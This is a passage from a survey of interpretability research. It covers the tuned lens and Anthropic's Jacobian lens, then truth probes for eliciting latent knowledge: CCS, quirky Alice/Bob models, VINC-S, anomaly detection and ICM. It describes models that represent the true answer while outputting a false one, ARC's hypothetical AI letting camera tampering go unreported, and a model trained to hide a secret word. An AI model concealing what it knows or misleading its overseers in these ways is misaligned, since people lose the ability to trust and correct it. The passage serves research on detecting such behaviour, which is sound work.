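Despite the perfect scores, the experiment gives little reason to use the tuned lens for this job, because the baseline in the last column did as well or better on eight of the nine tasks. Every attack also used the same sentence, apart from the wrong answer in it, and a detector might do worse against attackers who vary their wording.

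Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to test whether easier questions need less computation. They measured each question's prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. They measured difficulty by the training step after which the top answer stopped changing, using 143 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. The two measures were positively correlated on all eleven tasks in the results, with rank correlations from 0.16 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, to 0.66 on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of the tasks, and on two of those the logit lens's correlation was negative.

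### Is a reading a belief?

A series of lens readings can be described as a model changing its mind, and Belrose and colleagues based one of their arguments against the logit lens on this comparison. A rational person's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who can predict the change should already have made it. If the logit lens always gives "the" too low a probability in the middle layers, an observer knows that the probability will rise later, whatever the text. Such a reading can't be the model's current belief in the sense that a rational person has beliefs.

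Removing the bias makes it possible to interpret the lens's output as the model's prediction at that layer, but doesn't prove that this interpretation is correct. If the tuned lens outputs "Paris" at layer 10, an affine map trained on many other passages can predict "Paris" from that layer's hidden state. The model may already have computed the answer by then, or the hidden state may only contain information from which the answer can be predicted.

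The tuned lens also shows what the model predicts as the next token, not what is true. A model that continues a liar's speech should predict a lie, and even a perfect lens would show that lie. Earlier work had given models a few worked examples with wrong answers and found that intermediate layers were often more accurate than the final one. Belrose and colleagues reproduced this with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had not been useful. On one task, accuracy peaked partway through the network and fell to chance by the end. A model can therefore contain information about the right answer and still give the wrong one, and truth probes try to exploit this.

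### Later uses

The method needs only layers that add updates to a running sum, so it isn't limited to transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks that read text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba, the readings from the earliest layers were mostly the input tokens, because the model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and back.

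Researchers still used the tuned lens in 2026 to check results from simpler methods. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied when open models can explain closed ones. In an exploratory test with a single seed, it replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much.

### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The most serious challenge to the tuned lens came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which also inserts a matrix before the unembedding but obtains it differently. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a tiny change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last hidden state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The team averaged it over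 positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to identify words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than the next word in one passage.

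*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the difference with a small reproduction. To complete "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the open model Gemma 3 4B must identify the spider before it can give the number of legs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then shifted to words such as "legs". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

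Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The J-lens found the step most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. In one case, the answer was "red" and Mars was the intermediate step. The J-lens displayed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens displayed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The tuned lens's training rewards this kind of guessing ahead. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, similarly explains that a map fitted to later states learns whatever tends to follow from a thought, whereas a Jacobian captures only the effect of slightly increasing that thought.

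The team also found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Lower perplexity in those layers is therefore weak evidence that the lens has found an early version of the model's prediction for a particular input.

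In these results, the tuned lens was still the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, its original purpose, and this held at every depth. The J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The tuned lens therefore remains the natural choice for measuring things like prediction depth, the point at which the final answer becomes predictable. For finding hidden steps in a model's reasoning, Anthropic's evidence favours the J-lens, and the logit lens, which needs no training, is a decent substitute in later layers.

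### Replications, good and bad

Anthropic designed the J-lens and tested it mostly on its own closed models, but it released code, and others soon tried the method. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals, published ready-made J-lenses for 36 models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through a model made that word the top prediction for at least 92% of words in 18 of 19 open models. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when the researchers added the vector at a later layer.

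The invited review's tests on Qwen 3.6 27B worked with multilingual prompts and misspelled words but failed with poetry and arithmetic. On questions that depend on an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer's vector worked better than swapping the intermediate's, so the test couldn't show that the model relied on the intermediate. The reviewer thought mistakes in the experiments or a weaker model might explain the failures.

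Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, explain more specifically where the method fails. Working with Gemma 3 4B, they replaced one word's J-lens vector with another's, such as France's with Japan's, and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked for 73% of country and capital pairs and 45% of product and company pairs. It almost never worked for antonyms and translations, although copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new word succeeded at least 80% of the time, so the model had the information in a form that the J-lens couldn't read. The swap tended to work less well for words with more dictionary senses, perhaps because averaging over contexts blurs a word whose effect depends on context.

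That fits *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady across token positions, and consistent between contexts. A document's topic is a good candidate for such a direction, but a word's part of speech changes too quickly from token to token. The paper also points out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any actual prompt.

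In *MicroLens*, Zahedi and colleagues also found that the logit lens's direction worked better than the J-lens's for making Gemma say a chosen word immediately. The logit lens's direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the J-lens's reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30. This complicates the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which describes the logit and tuned lenses as tools for reading that are of little use for intervening.

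Their most useful result for anyone reading a lens is that it can find information the model doesn't use. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the J-lens could find "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the position where the model answers. Changing the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the copy at the answer position.

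## Can a probe recover what a model knows when its answers are false?

Unlike a lens, a truth probe is supposed to find the true answer in the hidden states even when the model is about to output a false one. The hard part is checking that the probe has found the model's latent knowledge and not something correlated with it.

### The problem as ARC described it

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people favour the plans whose predicted footage looks good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera. The AI has to represent the tampering internally to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem of eliciting latent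 knowledge (ELK) is how to get the AI to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for cases simple enough to check. A reporter could get those cases right by translating the AI's own understanding into words (ARC's "direct translator") or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe (the "human simulator"). The two give different answers only when the footage fools people, which is when the reporter matters most. Mistakes in the training answers would even favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce them.

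A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. It may learn what a human would believe instead of what is true.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method designed to work without labels. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher writes each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and CCS takes a hidden state from each text in this contrast pair.

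The most obvious difference between the two states is that one comes from "Yes" and the other from "No". CCS removes most of it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives the statement a probability $p^+$ and its negation a probability $p^-$. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

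The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe trained on that term alone could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better score.

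Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. The team also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of the answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is the closest to the ELK problem, but it comes from one model, since the wrong answers had little effect on most of the others.

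### What had CCS found?

Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) soon showed that part of the accuracy came from the scoring. Because the scorer can flip all of a probe's answers, no probe scores below 50%, and Roger found that probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Collin Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. This is a fair point, but random probes are a better baseline than a coin toss.

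At Nora Belrose's suggestion, Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Twenty directions in a row did nearly as well as the first. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. CCS had found one of many directions that correlate with truth, so there was little reason to call that direction the model's record of its beliefs.

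Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. A simpler method, CRC, subtracts one state in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. It has no special loss, yet its accuracy averaged 69.2% in the original tests, only two points below CCS.

Later work supports this. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that CCS's second term both prevents hedging and pushes the probe towards directions with high variance. They replaced the loss with a problem that has an exact solution and got similar accuracy. Their version also doesn't depend on a random starting point, which made CCS's accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 14 points on one dataset.

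A more basic objection is that the CCS loss rewards any feature that takes opposite values for opposite answers, and truth is only one such feature. Suppose a movie review comes with a note saying whether Alice thinks it is positive. A probe could give "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" a probability of 0 when Alice thinks the review is positive, and the reverse when she doesn't. Its loss would be zero whatever the review said. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss this way. When they added such notes at random, unsupervised probes picked up Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. ARC had worried about a reporter that learns what somebody believes, and training the probes without labels did not prevent that here.

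### Quirky models

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of ELK methods because models mostly answer them correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers differ from the truth in a known way. They finetuned eight base models (six Pythia models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

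In the addition dataset, Bob's error is to add one to the first digit of the sum. The correct labels and Bob's labels for three prompts would be:

| Prompt | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 34 + 25 = 59 | True | False |
| 34 + 25 = 69 | False | True |
| 34 + 25 = 58 | False | False |

Other errors are more like the ones people make. In the capitals dataset, for instance, Bob treats a region's largest city as its capital.

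In the main test, researchers train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones. The easy questions are the easiest quarter of the dataset, and the hard ones are the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. The setup copies the situation ARC described, where people can check only simple cases. The probe could learn to predict either the truth or the model's answer, because the two match on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's.

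The choice of layer matters a great deal because early layers contain little usable information and probes on late layers sometimes follow Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured how far each layer's probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5 on the kind of question it was trained on, and used the earliest layer that reached 95% of the largest margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first layer to score at least 0.88. This method requires no examples from Bob.

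They graded probes by performance gap recovered (PGR). The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts, both on the final layer. Averaged over models and datasets, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe 0.79:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76$$

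The paper's figure, calculated before rounding, is 75%. Without the step from easy to hard questions, the same kind of probe recovered 89%.

| Probe | PGR, trained on Alice's easy questions | PGR, trained on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | – |
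| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CRC | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Only CCS and CRC can use unlabelled examples, so only they have a score in the last column. The attraction of these methods was that they could train on questions nobody can answer, but doing so made them much worse. Their one advantage was that they rarely followed Bob's answers. If they did well on Alice's questions, they usually did well on Bob's too, whereas probes trained with labels were less predictable.

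The results behind these averages varied widely by dataset. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on SciQ, a set of science questions. The PGR on capitals was negative, which means little because the floor and ceiling were only 0.04 apart.

The results are good evidence that these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached 0.862, close to the 0.867 in Alice's. PGR also rose with the capability of the base model, which is encouraging for using probes on stronger systems.

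### An attempt to improve on CCS

In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere began work on a more robust successor to CCS. They called it VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Like CRC, it looks for a single direction $w$ in the hidden states, and scores each candidate direction on four properties.

The variance term favours directions that give different statements very different scores. The invariance term penalises different scores for paraphrases, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris". The negative covariance term favours opposite scores for a statement and its negation. Where trusted labels exist, the supervision term favours directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one.

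CRC already combines two of these properties, as EleutherAI showed with a standard identity. If $a$ is a statement's score and $b$ its negation's, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

Suppose two statements score 1 and −1. If their negations score −1 and 1, subtracting each negation's score from its statement's score gives 2 and −2, which have a variance of 4. If the negations also score 1 and −1, the differences are both zero. Maximising the variance of the differences therefore automatically favours opposite scores for a statement and its negation.

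VINC-S writes each property as a matrix and adds them with adjustable weights:

$$A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}$$

It then chooses the $w$ of length one that maximises $w^{T}Aw$. An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning ($Aw = \lambda w$), and the solution is the one with the largest $\lambda$. A computer can find it directly, so VINC-S avoids the problems that random starts cause in CCS. But an eigenvector can point either way, so VINC-S still needs some labels to decide which end means "true".

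Before doing this, VINC-S has to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", which it does with LEACE, another EleutherAI method. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting a concept if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. Without this step, a probe could learn to detect which word ends the text, since that is the largest difference within a pair. VINC-S also uses LEACE to erase which paraphrase template a statement came from.

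The guarantee does not extend to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score's AUROC can stay above 0.5 even when the two classes have equal averages. For example, if every state in one class scores 0, and the states in the other score −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are 0, but a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second 75% of the time.

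EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". In tests on quirky models, averaged over all layers with prompts in a standard format, the best versions of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for the simple difference in means and 0.611 for CRC. The best versions also gave no weight to negation consistency, the idea that CCS started from, possibly because the final score already subtracts the negation's score from the statement's, so the extra term adds little.

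The code is still available, although hopes for the method have faded. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that contains CCS, supervised probes and VINC, an earlier version without the supervision term. The package uses VINC by default and directs users to EleutherAI's elk channel for help.

### Detecting that something is wrong

A less ambitious goal is to notice when a model's answer shouldn't be trusted, without recovering the right one. Mallen and colleagues took the probe's output at every layer and treated the list of outputs as one vector $x$ per question. They fitted a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to Alice's easy questions. A new question's anomaly score was its distance from that distribution:

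$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This fitting used no examples from Bob. The detector still distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly on most of the arithmetic datasets.

The detector may partly be responding to the name. On capitals, SciQ and an authorship dataset, where the models had learned little difference between Alice's answers and Bob's, AUROC was lower but still between 0.69 and 0.90. Using the detector in practice would also require choosing a threshold. A detector fitted to easy questions might flag honest answers to hard ones, and AUROC does not measure how often that would happen at a given threshold.

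### Beyond the keyword

Quirky models may be easier to probe than a model that learned to mislead people in ordinary training. The finetuning that taught Bob's errors also taught the correct answers for Alice, which encouraged the model to keep computing them. A model rewarded only for convincing falsehoods might not keep computing the correct answers.

Even small changes to the set-up affected the results. Finetuning all the weights instead of a small add-on reduced the best probe's PGR from 0.76 to 0.69, in a comparison that left out the largest Pythia model. When Mallen and colleagues varied the style of the prompts for Mistral 7B, the best kind of probe dropped only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83, but CCS dropped from 0.67 to −0.01.

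In 2025 researchers studied a different kind of concealment by training a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word was not in the training text or the prompt. Both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped to recover it, which suggests that methods that examine a model's internals can work even when no keyword triggers the behaviour. But methods that used only the model's outputs also worked. The investigators also knew in advance that they were looking for a single word, and an auditor of a real system would rarely know that much.

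Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to learning without labels, with Burns among the authors. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, and then finetunes the model on them. For a set of labels $D$, it maximises

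$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

where $P$ measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

ICM performed as well as training on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on checking solutions to school maths problems. It guessed an author's gender from blog posts with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The team also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

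This is much stronger evidence than CCS provided that a model can supply its own training signal. But ICM finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and it did no better than chance when the team defined good poems as those that mention the sun. This limitation is harmless for an arbitrary taste in poetry, but it is a problem if the model represents "what people will accept" more prominently than "what is true".

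Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Using Llama 3.1 models with no post-training, they compared prompting methods, CCS, a version of CRC, and probes trained on easy labelled statements. None of these techniques was reliable on all three of the paper's challenges.

Prominent features other than truth were one challenge for the methods. When a prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Nearly all methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct.

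Another challenge was lopsided training data, which is normal when the thing to detect is rare. The team tested whether the methods could pick out malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on easy labelled statements, which compared the sizes of numbers, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it did so on the 70B model (0.87) but not the 8B one (0.67). Imbalance did not hurt CCS on maths problems, where it did at least as well when every solution in its training set was wrong as when half were right.

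The last challenge was to show uncertainty about questions with no factual answer. The methods were often as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. The summary post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that one method, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels, ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

These results suggest that the 75% from quirky models reflects favourable conditions, especially since probes trained on easy labelled examples were among the methods that struggled. They are less direct evidence against ICM, because Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that finetune the model and instead used the repeated prompting method, which needs less compute, as a substitute for ICM. They also left out models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Their main practical warning is that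 people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a probe that had learned the wrong thing could keep failing unnoticed.
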